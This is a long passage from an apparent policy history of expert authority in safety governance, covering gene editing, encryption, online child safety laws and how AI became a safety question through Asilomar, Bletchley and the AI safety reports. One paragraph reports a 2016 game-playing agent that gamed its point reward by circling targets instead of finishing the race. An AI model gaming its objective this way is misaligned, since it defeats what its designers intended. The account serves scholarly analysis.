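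This reply works well while the technique is unsafe, but research into safety also brings the technique closer to use. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to find out whether embryos could be edited safely. If it shows that they can, it will have met the condition everyone shares, and governments will have to settle the remaining questions while a company waits for their decision.

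The scientific meetings have also paid some attention to distribution. The third summit, in London in 2023, said that heritable editing remained unacceptable for now. It also called the prices of gene therapies for existing patients unsustainable and asked governments and companies to make access fair, since it could not set prices itself.

In a 2018 article in *Nature*, Jasanoff and Hurlbut proposed a global observatory for gene editing. It would collect ethical and political views from many cultures, track how the debate changed, and bring together people who do not normally meet. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes such proposals as a more substantial reform than adding public consultation to an expert process. Jasanoff and Hurlbut later founded the observatory with Saha, and it held an international summit in Massachusetts in May 2025. It can put questions on the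 agenda that a safety committee would leave out, but it cannot approve or stop an experiment.

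## The internet, 1993 to 2026: network security and child safety

Governments began treating the internet as a danger in the 1990s, for two largely separate reasons. Security officials worried about attacks on computer networks and criminals and spies who could hide their messages. Legislators and parents worried about what children would see. Each concern gave authority to different people. The two concerns came together in the 2020s, when the European Commission wanted messaging companies to search private messages for images of child abuse.

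### Two meanings of computer security

Around 2000, a group of American researchers tried to work out what a secure web browser should do for its users. *Computer Security* (Nissenbaum, Friedman and Felten, 2001) explains that they first had to choose between two meanings of "security". In the ordinary meaning, security protects computer users from damage, intrusion and snooping. The other meaning comes from national security. Encrypted email improves security in the first sense, but may threaten it in the second by helping terrorists plan an attack.

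The paper compares this to an unsafe neighborhood. Residents could buy stronger locks, or set up constant surveillance and strip-search anyone who looked suspicious. Both might prevent burglaries, but the second treats many innocent people as suspects. The paper uses the ordinary meaning for browsers.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum distinguished "technical computer security" from "cybersecurity" in *Where Computer Security Meets National Security* (2005). According to Good Authority's *The political science of cybersecurity I*, people who take the technical approach see attacks as varied and often as mere nuisances, which system administrators can handle. People who take the cybersecurity approach see possible threats to the whole country, which call for a partly secret defense organized by the government.

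*Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) uses securitization theory to examine who gains authority from the second approach. Defense and security bodies gained authority. President Clinton set up a commission on critical infrastructure in 1996, the Department of Homeland Security later took a leading role, and NATO backed a cyber defense center in Estonia in 2008. But these bodies had to share their authority with computer scientists and with the companies that owned most of the networks. Hansen and Nissenbaum call the scientists' part "technification", which means presenting an issue as one that only technical experts can solve and that raises no political disagreement. Members of the public then lack both the clearance to see the evidence and the training to judge it.

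Their main example is Estonia. In 2007 its government moved a Soviet war memorial out of a park in the capital, which many ethnic Russians took as an attack on their place in the country. The protests led to 1,300 arrests and one death. Attackers then overwhelmed the websites of the parliament, news media and the two largest banks. Estonian officials spoke of terrorism and blamed Russia, but they could not prove who was responsible, and NATO did not treat the attacks as military action. Hansen and Nissenbaum note that the government's account in the international press left out the grievances of Russian-speaking Estonians. A government trying to prevent another attack probably needs to know about those grievances, even though an engineer restoring a bank's website does not.

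### The Clipper Chip

In the encryption disputes, technical experts opposed the security agencies. On April 16, 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper Chip, a device designed by the National Security Agency (NSA) to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authorization could combine the halves to listen to calls. The NSA kept the encryption method secret. The government let five outside cryptographers examine it, and everyone else had to trust their report.

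Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a weakness without knowing the secret method. Each call began with a block of data that allowed police to find the right key. The receiving chip checked a 16-bit code to make sure that nobody had tampered with this block. Sixteen bits allow only

$$2^{16} = 65{,}536$$

different codes, so a caller who kept sending random blocks would get a fake one accepted after about 65,000 tries on average, which took less than an hour. The caller could then use the NSA's own encryption without the police being able to find the key. Blaze published this in 1994.

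Other critics said that a store of everyone's keys would attract thieves, and that foreigners would not buy telephones whose keys the US government held. Officials often answered that critics would think differently if they could see the secret evidence. Congress had asked the National Research Council to study encryption policy, and 13 of the 16 members of its committee obtained security clearances. The committee concluded in its 1996 report that the country could debate the policy reasonably without classified information. By then the Clipper chip had failed commercially, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of its limits on exporting encryption.

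The cryptographers succeeded where the residents around Three Mile Island had failed, partly because they could use the agencies' own terms and argue that the Clipper chip would make Americans less secure. Blaze could also demonstrate a flaw in it. They had advantages unrelated to framing as well, since software companies wanted to sell strong encryption and programmers could write it without a license, while building a reactor required one.

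Some officials later changed their minds. Mike McConnell, who ran the NSA when the government introduced the chip, argued in a 2010 debate that the country was dangerously exposed to cyberattack. In 2015 he and two other former officials wrote in the *Washington Post* that widespread encryption, with no special access for the government, served the public better. He still took the threat seriously, but now saw encryption as part of the defense.

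### Scanning private messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material. The proposal covered end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message. The company cannot search such messages, so the user's phone would have to check them before encrypting them, a method called client-side scanning.

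The leading advocates were now the EU's home affairs commissioner and child protection groups. Civil society groups were divided over this proposal, though few had supported the Clipper Chip. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed, joined 108 other organizations in asking for a strong law, according to IWF (2026). Stop Scanning Me's *133 civil society groups call on the EU to withdraw the CSA* lists groups for children's health and for victims of online abuse among the opponents.

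Many cryptographers objected again. In September 2025, nearly 500 researchers from 34 countries signed a letter against the proposal (Help Net Security, *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*). They argued that scanning on phones would create a weak point attackers could use, and that a government could later extend the scanning to political messages. They also said that software could not reliably tell abuse from other private pictures, such as those teenagers send each other consensually.

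Mistakes are a serious problem because people send so many messages. To use invented figures, suppose Europeans send a billion images a day and one in a million is illegal. A detector that catches 90 percent of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others would report 900 illegal images and about a million innocent ones, so fewer than 1 report in 1,000 would be correct. Searching only for known images produces far fewer false alarms, because the software compares each picture's digital fingerprint with those on a list. The Internet Watch Foundation considers this method effective and protective of privacy, but the researchers reply that small changes to a picture can defeat it.

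The researchers also recommended education about consent and better hotlines for victims. These may be good ideas, but cryptographers have no special expertise in preventing abuse, so this part of the letter deserves less deference than the part about encryption.

The opponents have won most of the argument about encryption so far. In November 2025 the EU's governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position, and in 2026 negotiators provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), they still disagree about how far companies may scan other messages voluntarily. At least nine governments want to let companies look for known images, new images and adults who approach children for sex. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, with approval in advance.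 The next negotiating session is due on December 8, 2026. If it fails, temporary rules will still allow voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages until April 2028.

Much of what the public knows about these talks comes from leaks, including a German diplomatic cable and the classified documents that Meister (2026) published in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*. EU institutions often negotiate laws behind closed doors, so the secrecy does not show that they now treat child protection as a national security matter.

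### From indecency to a duty of care

American legislators had first tried to protect children online through criminal law. The Communications Decency Act, which President Clinton signed in February 1996, set a penalty of up to two years in prison for anyone who knowingly displayed "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Its sponsor, Senator James Exon, had shown colleagues a binder of pornographic pictures from the internet. Supporters also cited a student's study of online pornography that *Time* had featured on its cover, although other researchers soon found serious faults in the study.

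The American Civil Liberties Union sued, along with groups including an AIDS information service and a gay and lesbian news site. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the main provisions. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that the government had a strong interest in protecting children, but wrote that this did not justify suppressing so much speech between adults. He also pointed out that Congress had held no hearings on the provisions. A free speech objection could therefore defeat a safety law, because the Constitution protects speech and judges had to hear the objection, while a complaint about who owned the network would have had no such protection.

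Section 230, another part of the 1996 act, survived. It protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, so the companies mostly decided what children could see. In 2025 the Supreme Court gave some of this power back to legislators when it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages.

Britain chose a model from industrial safety. Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, proposed that social media companies owe their users a "duty of care", like an employer's duty to protect workers from foreseeable harm. The Online Safety Act 2023 turned this proposal into a set of duties and made Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for enforcing them. The duties apply mainly to a company's systems, so Ofcom does not rule on individual posts.

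Each company must first write a risk assessment. At an imagined photo-sharing app popular with teenagers, staff go through 17 kinds of illegal content, such as terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse. For each kind, they estimate how likely users are to encounter it and how badly it could hurt them, taking into account features such as private messages from strangers. They then give each kind a risk level, choose safety measures, keep a record and review the assessment when the app changes. Because children use the app, staff must also assess legal material that could harm children of different ages, including posts that encourage self-harm or eating disorders.

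As with a nuclear plant, the operator does the first analysis because it knows the system best. This gives authority to the company's own safety staff, and outsiders see little of their data. But Ofcom can demand the records, and it can fine a company £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to block a service in Britain, and some managers can be prosecuted if the company withholds information. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests, including one for its risk assessment.

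Ofcom may also order a company to search for child abuse images, even in private messages. After encrypted services threatened to leave Britain, a minister told Parliament before the bill passed that Ofcom would order such searches only when they were technically feasible.

### "Legal but harmful"

The government's original bill went further, requiring the largest platforms to assess material that was legal but harmful to adults and to state how they would treat it, though they could have chosen to leave it up. Opponents, including several Conservative politicians, argued that companies would remove lawful speech to stay out of trouble. In November 2022 the government dropped these duties. It kept the requirement that platforms enforce their own rules consistently, and required the largest ones to give adults tools to filter out some kinds of content, such as posts that promote suicide.

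The duties to protect children from legal content stayed in the bill. An app could therefore have to keep a post praising extreme dieting away from a 15-year-old girl but be free to show it to her mother. The difference came from how much weight Parliament gave to free speech for each audience. Child safety rules have been harder to oppose on free speech grounds, which may also explain why US plans to preempt state AI laws make an exception for them.

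### Australia's minimum age

Australia went beyond managing risks on social media. Since December 10, 2025, it has required platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to prevent anyone under 16 from having an account. Companies risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

Researchers had less influence on this decision than a theory of expert authority would predict. The campaign gained strength in 2024 after South Australia's premier, Peter Malinauskas, took up the idea of a ban. His wife had been reading *The Anxious Generation*, in which the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health. Malinauskas asked Robert French, a former chief justice, to work out how a ban could operate. Bereaved parents, a radio host and News Corp newspapers campaigned for a national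 law.

In October 2024, more than 140 academics and child welfare experts signed an open letter calling an age limit on social media "too blunt an instrument". They wanted safer platforms and worried that children would lose contact with friends and sources of help. The Australian Human Rights Commission, which includes the National Children's Commissioner, also had serious reservations. A parliamentary committee that had studied social media for months did not recommend a ban.

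The researchers had some evidence for their view. In a 2019 analysis of large surveys, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in adolescents' well-being. But if social media badly hurt 1 child in 1,000 and left the rest unaffected, a survey of the whole group would show almost no effect. Parents who had lost a child were talking about such rare cases, so both sides could have been right about the facts they knew. The surveys could not settle whether to restrict every child to protect a few.

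Parliament passed the law in late November 2024. A Senate inquiry gave the public about one day to comment, received some 15,000 submissions and held one short hearing. The government said the matter was urgent, but the law gave companies a year to prepare, so the public could probably have had a few weeks to comment.

eSafety, the online safety regulator that enforces the law, published the first figures in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026). Only about two million Australians are between 10 and 15 years old, so many of the 4.7 million accounts must have been duplicates, unused, or held by the same children on different platforms.

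Surveys of children found a smaller change. In eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 percent before the law to 42.1 percent about three months after it began. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or in what they did offline, and 65.4 percent said the restrictions had not affected them. The share of parents who did not know their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent. But fewer children thought most people their age used social media, which matters if some had joined only to avoid being left out.

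The survey compared the same children before and after the law, and they were a few months older the second time. Older children are more likely to have accounts, so the law may have reduced account ownership somewhat more than the drop suggests. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports a separate study of 408 adolescents that also suggests that the law had some effect. More than 85 percent of under-16s continued to use restricted platforms, but daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 while it rose among those over 16, who were exempt.

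These results are better evidence that enforcement is weak than that life without social media is good or bad for children, because so few children stopped using it. The government plans higher penalties and has defended the law by comparing it to the minimum drinking age, which teenagers also evade. The published data cover only the first months, and eSafety was due to survey families again in November and December 2026.

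### New voices, separate questions

In Britain, the child safety debate brought in people whom earlier internet disputes had mostly ignored. Ian Russell became a leading campaigner after his 14-year-old daughter Molly took her own life in 2017. In her last six months, she had saved, liked or shared about 2,100 Instagram posts related to depression, self-harm or suicide. At the 2022 inquest, a child psychiatrist testified that he had slept badly for weeks after seeing the material, and the coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Russell and other bereaved families then won a provision that lets Ofcom obtain data for coroners investigating a child's death. The Online Safety Act also requires Ofcom to consult the Children's Commissioner and public health experts when it writes its codes.

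Britain therefore changed who took part in the debate more than it narrowed the debate. Australia also listened to new people, especially parents, but its rushed inquiry gave researchers and young people little chance to change the law. They have had more influence on the evaluation, but by then Parliament had already decided to have an age limit. Stanford University's Social Media Lab and 11 experts in fields such as psychology and public health advise eSafety, and members of its youth council help interpret the findings.

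The new participants mostly discussed harm to users, while other institutions dealt with the power of the largest companies. Britain passed a separate digital competition law in 2024, and its competition authority used it the next year to designate Google for special rules in search. Separating the issues let specialists handle each one, but safety rules can also affect competition, because a large platform can spread the cost of a risk assessment over millions of users. In December 2024, the volunteer who ran a London cycling forum announced that he would close it because of the new safety duties.

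Privacy regulators handle most complaints about how companies collect and sell personal data. Age checks can make these privacy problems worse, since a company may ask for a face scan or an identity document. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained pictures of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to dispute decisions about their age.

These laws have done the least for the moderators who view the worst material. Ofcom's codes call for trained and well-resourced moderators, mainly so that companies find and remove harmful content quickly. Many moderators work for contractors in other countries, where British and Australian safety regulators have no authority over their employment. In Kenya, former Facebook moderators went to a labor court to sue Meta and the contractors that had hired them. A psychiatrist who examined them for the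 case diagnosed more than 140 with post-traumatic stress disorder.

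## How frontier AI became a safety question, 2015 to 2023

In 2015 "AI safety" was a small field of researchers who worried that future AI systems might outperform people and pursue goals their designers had not intended. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by an American charity evaluator, mentions two institutes, each with a budget of about $1 million a year, and a few newer groups. In 2023 the British prime minister hosted a summit on AI safety, and Britain and the United States were both setting up government institutes for it.

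### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, brought safety researchers together with leading AI developers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The organizing committee included the three founders of DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought a year earlier. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), no reporters attended, and nobody could repeat another participant's words without permission. The program went beyond safety to include an afternoon on how to gain wealth from AI without harming workers. Another afternoon was about whether an AI could rapidly improve itself beyond human control.

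The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter linked to the meeting, called for research in economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science. Elon Musk, who had attended, gave $10 million for grants, about ten times the yearly budget of either older institute. Most of the money was for technical research, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge center that studies threats to humanity's survival.

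In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a sequel at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how staff collected existing proposals for managing AI and condensed them into a list of principles. Participants commented on the list before the meeting, rewrote it in small groups and then voted. The 23 principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported became the Asilomar AI Principles.

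Critics of the safety field often leave out what the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) say about distribution and culture. Principle 14 says that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and principle 15 says that the prosperity it creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Under principle 11, AI should be compatible with cultural diversity. Principle 23 would allow superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, only for the benefit of everyone "rather than one state or organization".

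None of the principles was binding. The resident who objected to the waste plant's profits could quote principle 15 to a company, but it doesn't set a share of profits to be distributed or give her anywhere to complain. The principles on safety were just as vague, but Musk's grants were already paying researchers to turn them into problems engineers could work on. Ideas for sharing the wealth made less progress. In 2020 researchers at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, but the leading companies did not adopt it. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution without the force of law, quoted all 23 principles.

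Some participants thought distribution mattered for safety itself. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the organizers that people were more likely to misuse AI in a very unequal society. Daniel Weld, a computer scientist, signed the principles but said he worried much more about job losses than about a machine turning on people.

Blue and Hogan argue that the institute copied the 1975 model. In both cases an invited group of experts wrote principles for everyone else, and the public had no chance to shape the agenda. They think the AI meeting was worse because publicly funded biologists had led the 1975 meeting, while many people at the AI one had money at stake. They also think the AI meeting promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority, and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing.

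Blue and Hogan's account of the meeting contains errors. They put attendance at more than 1,000, but the organizers' page, *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), lists 157 people, and IIIM, an Icelandic institute whose director attended, gives the number as 150. Blue and Hogan may have confused participants with signatories, since about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles. They also name Meredith Whittaker among six prominent critics who were absent, but she is in the group photograph. The other five are not on the organizers' list. Kate Crawford, who spoke on a panel about law, is also in the photograph. Later that year, she and Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

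These errors barely weaken the complaint that the public was excluded, since a smaller invited meeting is even less open. But the 2017 agenda was broader than the 1975 one, and the organizers spent the first afternoon on how to automate work "without leaving people lacking income or purpose". Unlike in 1975, however, no agency was ready to turn the answers into rules.

### Fairness research and safety research

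Other researchers, in a field often called "AI ethics", were studying AI that companies and governments already used. They held a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in December 2014, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). Two annual conferences on these subjects, FAccT and AIES, began in 2018, as *AI Safety* (2024) notes.

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat went in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without finishing the race. To a safety researcher, this is a harmless example of a serious danger, because the program was optimizing for the goal its designers had written down instead of the one they meant.

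In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported a similar mistake in software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's medical costs and used them as a measure of illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 18 to 47 percent.

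Roytburg and Miller write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) that safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social systems that reproduce old inequalities. Both explanations fit the hospital software. Engineers could choose a better measure of illness without reforming the health system. But Obermeyer's team found the fault by comparing how the software treated Black and white patients, and a better measure would not explain why hospitals spent less on Black patients.

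AI safety and AI ethics also rely on different evidence. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from roughly 35 a year to 1,290, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total, and overtook ethics papers. Ninety-four percent of safety papers relied on automated measurements. Only 11 percent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because Silva and Oduro defined ethics papers as those about harm to people and groups.

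Safety researchers built much of their training outside universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes. Ethics researchers more often came through university departments, including law and the social sciences. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) finds blind spots in both fields and proposes that graduate students in AI work on real public problems as part of their training.

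Wealthy donors paid for much of the early safety research. Ethics researchers depended more on universities, foundations and technology companies, and those employed by companies could come into conflict with them over their research. Timnit Gebru, who co-led an ethics team at Google, left in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

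### How the safety community grew

In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving large sums to longtermist causes, including AI safety. Many of these causes had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), the social scientist Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used this money to take a semester off from teaching and saw it as an ordinary grant.

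In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and her colleagues analyzed web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions to learn how the AI safety community sustained itself and spread its ideas. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from people in the same movement, and go to work at an AI company while still reading safety research on the movement's forums. Because members had spread through companies, universities and policy groups, their ideas could reach officials by several routes.

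This helps explain why governments could find safety researchers so quickly in 2023. But the study did not cover other communities in similar depth, so we cannot conclude from it whether safety researchers are unusually insular. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences, funders and shared assumptions. The study also describes how people came to believe that AI might be catastrophic, which is separate from whether they are right.

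### The letters of 2023

On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable language model the public had seen. On March 22, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The letter warned of losing control of civilization, but it also warned of job losses and said that decisions about these risks should not be left to unelected technology leaders.

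Gebru and three of her co-authors on the paper that had led to her departure from Google replied to the letter within days. Blue and Hogan recount that the four called it misleading and said that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention from the companies responsible for the technology. The letter proposed giving society "a chance to adapt" to AI, whereas the four wanted people to shape it. Safety and ethics researchers were not always this hostile to each other. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites research by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh that found some ignoring each other, some coexisting and others trying to connect their work.

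No laboratory announced a pause. In April the British government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large models that developers adapt to many uses.

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. That comparison placed AI among problems that governments already hand to scientific advisers and security officials. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the pause letter, signed the statement. It was easier to accept because it proposed no pause or other policy, but it also left out jobs and the question of who should decide. On June 7 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

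### "AI safety on whose terms?"

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had helped lead science policy in the Biden White House, objected to this direction in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* that July. They pointed out that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They argued that the technical agenda was inadequate for the most important questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach, which treats a technology together with the people, organizations and rules around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

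Suppose engineers build a model that always does exactly what its owner intends. A landlord could use it to reject tenants from poor neighborhoods, and a government could use it to find dissidents. The engineers would have solved alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the intended goals. But people would still disagree about whose intentions it should serve, and no further test of the model could settle that.

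Technical safety researchers can reasonably argue that a fair process for choosing a powerful AI system's goal will not help much if nobody can make the system follow that goal reliably. Similarly, a city that votes on where its driverless buses should go still needs the buses to stop at red lights. Technical research is therefore necessary, but it does not give engineers the authority to choose the goal.

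In September the British government renamed its group the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Four companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had adopted the term in July for their own industry body. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called "frontier AI" "an undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

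The taskforce's first progress report announced advisers from AI research and national security, and said it was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed". Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, two scholars of technology, criticized this in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. They compared it to car design, where engineers tested seatbelts on dummies modeled on an average man and left women in greater danger. The comparison is about safety itself, since it suggests that engineers working alone will miss some physical harms. It would justify adding doctors and psychologists to the taskforce, but it gives less support for adding someone to speak about who profits from AI.

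### The Bletchley summit

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* limited the summit's focus to two kinds of risk. One was "misuse", where people might use AI to help carry out biological or cyber attacks. The other was "loss of control", where advanced systems might not follow human intentions. The government said that bias, misinformation and mass automation also mattered, but that existing international bodies and national institutions could handle them better.

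About 100 people would attend the summit, divided roughly among ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry and related organizations on the attendance list had their headquarters in the United States. The UK government also invited organizations that study AI's present harms. Its list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, whose founder, Joy Buolamwini, was one of the five critics missing from Asilomar in 2017.

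Many others thought the guest list was far too narrow. On October 30 more than 100 organizations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a "missed opportunity". They said the government had marginalized the workers and communities most affected by AI, such as people fired or unfairly profiled for a loan by an algorithm. Speakers raised some of these objections at the AI Fringe, a series of public events in London that week, but they could not negotiate with governments there.

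US Vice President Kamala Harris challenged the narrow scope from a stronger position. In a speech in London on the first day, she described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?" *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) reads her question as "safety for whom?" Harris kept the language of safety but wanted it to cover what she called "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities.

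President Biden had signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI two days earlier, and it covered civil rights and disruption to jobs as well as biological weapons. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough that groups with different aims can share it. That looseness helped the administration assemble a coalition, but in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) warned that treating a concern as a safety problem could also limit the remedies for it. If a company uses AI to watch its warehouse workers, for example, a safety policy may require an audit of the software for errors. The workers may want less surveillance, or more power over how the company uses it, and an accurate system could leave them worse off.

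The discussions at Bletchley were somewhat wider than the official focus. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* listed separate roundtables on misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and another on AI's effects on society, including bias, elections and global inequality. A government background paper had also named social harms among the main dangers. In its account of the meeting, the government reported substantive discussion of these wider effects but said that participants considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing.

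The speed of AI progress was one reason for the narrow focus. Matt Clifford, who helped lead the preparations, wrote in *What does the future of AI look like?* that much more powerful models with unknown capabilities were likely the following year. This concern was reasonable, since models did improve quickly. It justified dealing with dangerous capabilities soon, but it was a weaker reason to put off questions about jobs, which faster progress also made more urgent.

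Diplomacy probably mattered too. The UK government's *Nations and AI experts convene for day one* lists China among the attending countries, and Sunak had argued that a serious strategy had to include all the leading AI powers. China could discuss engineered viruses with the United States more easily than it could discuss government surveillance or independent trade unions. Yet the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 governments signed, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, also mentions human rights, privacy and bias. China signed it, so it could accept a broader list, at least when the wording was general and imposed no commitments.

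At the summit, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute to take over the taskforce's work, and leading companies agreed to let governments test new models. The institute planned to study effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities and loss of control. It had no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

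## How official documents define and measure AI risk, 2024 to 2026

The governments at Bletchley Park also agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, with Yoshua Bengio as its chair. The first full edition came out in January 2025, while the European Union and California were writing rules for the companies that build the most capable models. The report and both sets of rules had to list the harms they would cover, and those lists help determine which experts a company has to hire and which complaints it can leave to someone else.

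### The international reports

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) covers risks under 13 headings. Four concern malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and three concern malfunctions, including bias and loss of control. The other six are effects of widespread use: changes in the labor market, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, and harm to the environment, privacy and copyright.

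The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has only eight risk headings. It keeps the labor market and adds human autonomy, which includes the worry that people will lose skills they stop practicing. It drops the headings on bias, the research gap, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright.

Bengio and colleagues said they had narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They thought careful analysis was most valuable where uncertainty was high, and that other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel, could assess the broader effects. This is a reasonable division of labor, and dropping topics from the report mattered less than removing them from a law would have, since neither Bengio's group nor the UN panel can make rules. But the scope does not fully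 explain the choice of topics. The largest models need the largest data centers, so their energy use arises at the frontier at least as much as job losses do.

A footnote lists bias, the environment, privacy and copyright as subjects that only the earlier edition addressed. It omits market concentration and the research gap, which also lost their headings. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw even wrote in a foreword that the new edition reviews the concentration of power.

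The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report still covers the labor market, a distributive subject. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found less demand for writing and translation, more demand for some programming skills, and no significant effect on total employment so far. The economist Daron Acemoglu was a senior adviser on both editions, as was Alondra Nelson, who had co-written *AI safety on whose terms?*, so critics of the technical agenda had some access to the project.

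### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most advanced general-purpose models. A code of practice describes how to do this. Companies may comply in other ways, but signing the code is a convenient way to show that they are following the law. Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version to July 10, 2025.

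Independent experts led the drafting. The final chapter on safety, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

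The law firm Gilbert + Tobin writes that the drafters "seesawed" on what counted as a systemic risk. The first draft included large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft, discrimination had moved to a list of further risks that companies might consider. In the final version, automated AI research is no longer a separate risk, but companies must treat it as a possible source of others, including loss of control. The drafters also cut the number of commitments for the most advanced models from 16 in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to 10 in the final version.

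When a company compiles its own list of possible risks, it must draw on a set of examples that still includes discrimination, along with privacy, the environment, economic security and the concentration of power. But it has to assess these further only if it concludes that they are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely.

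### A weapon and a translator

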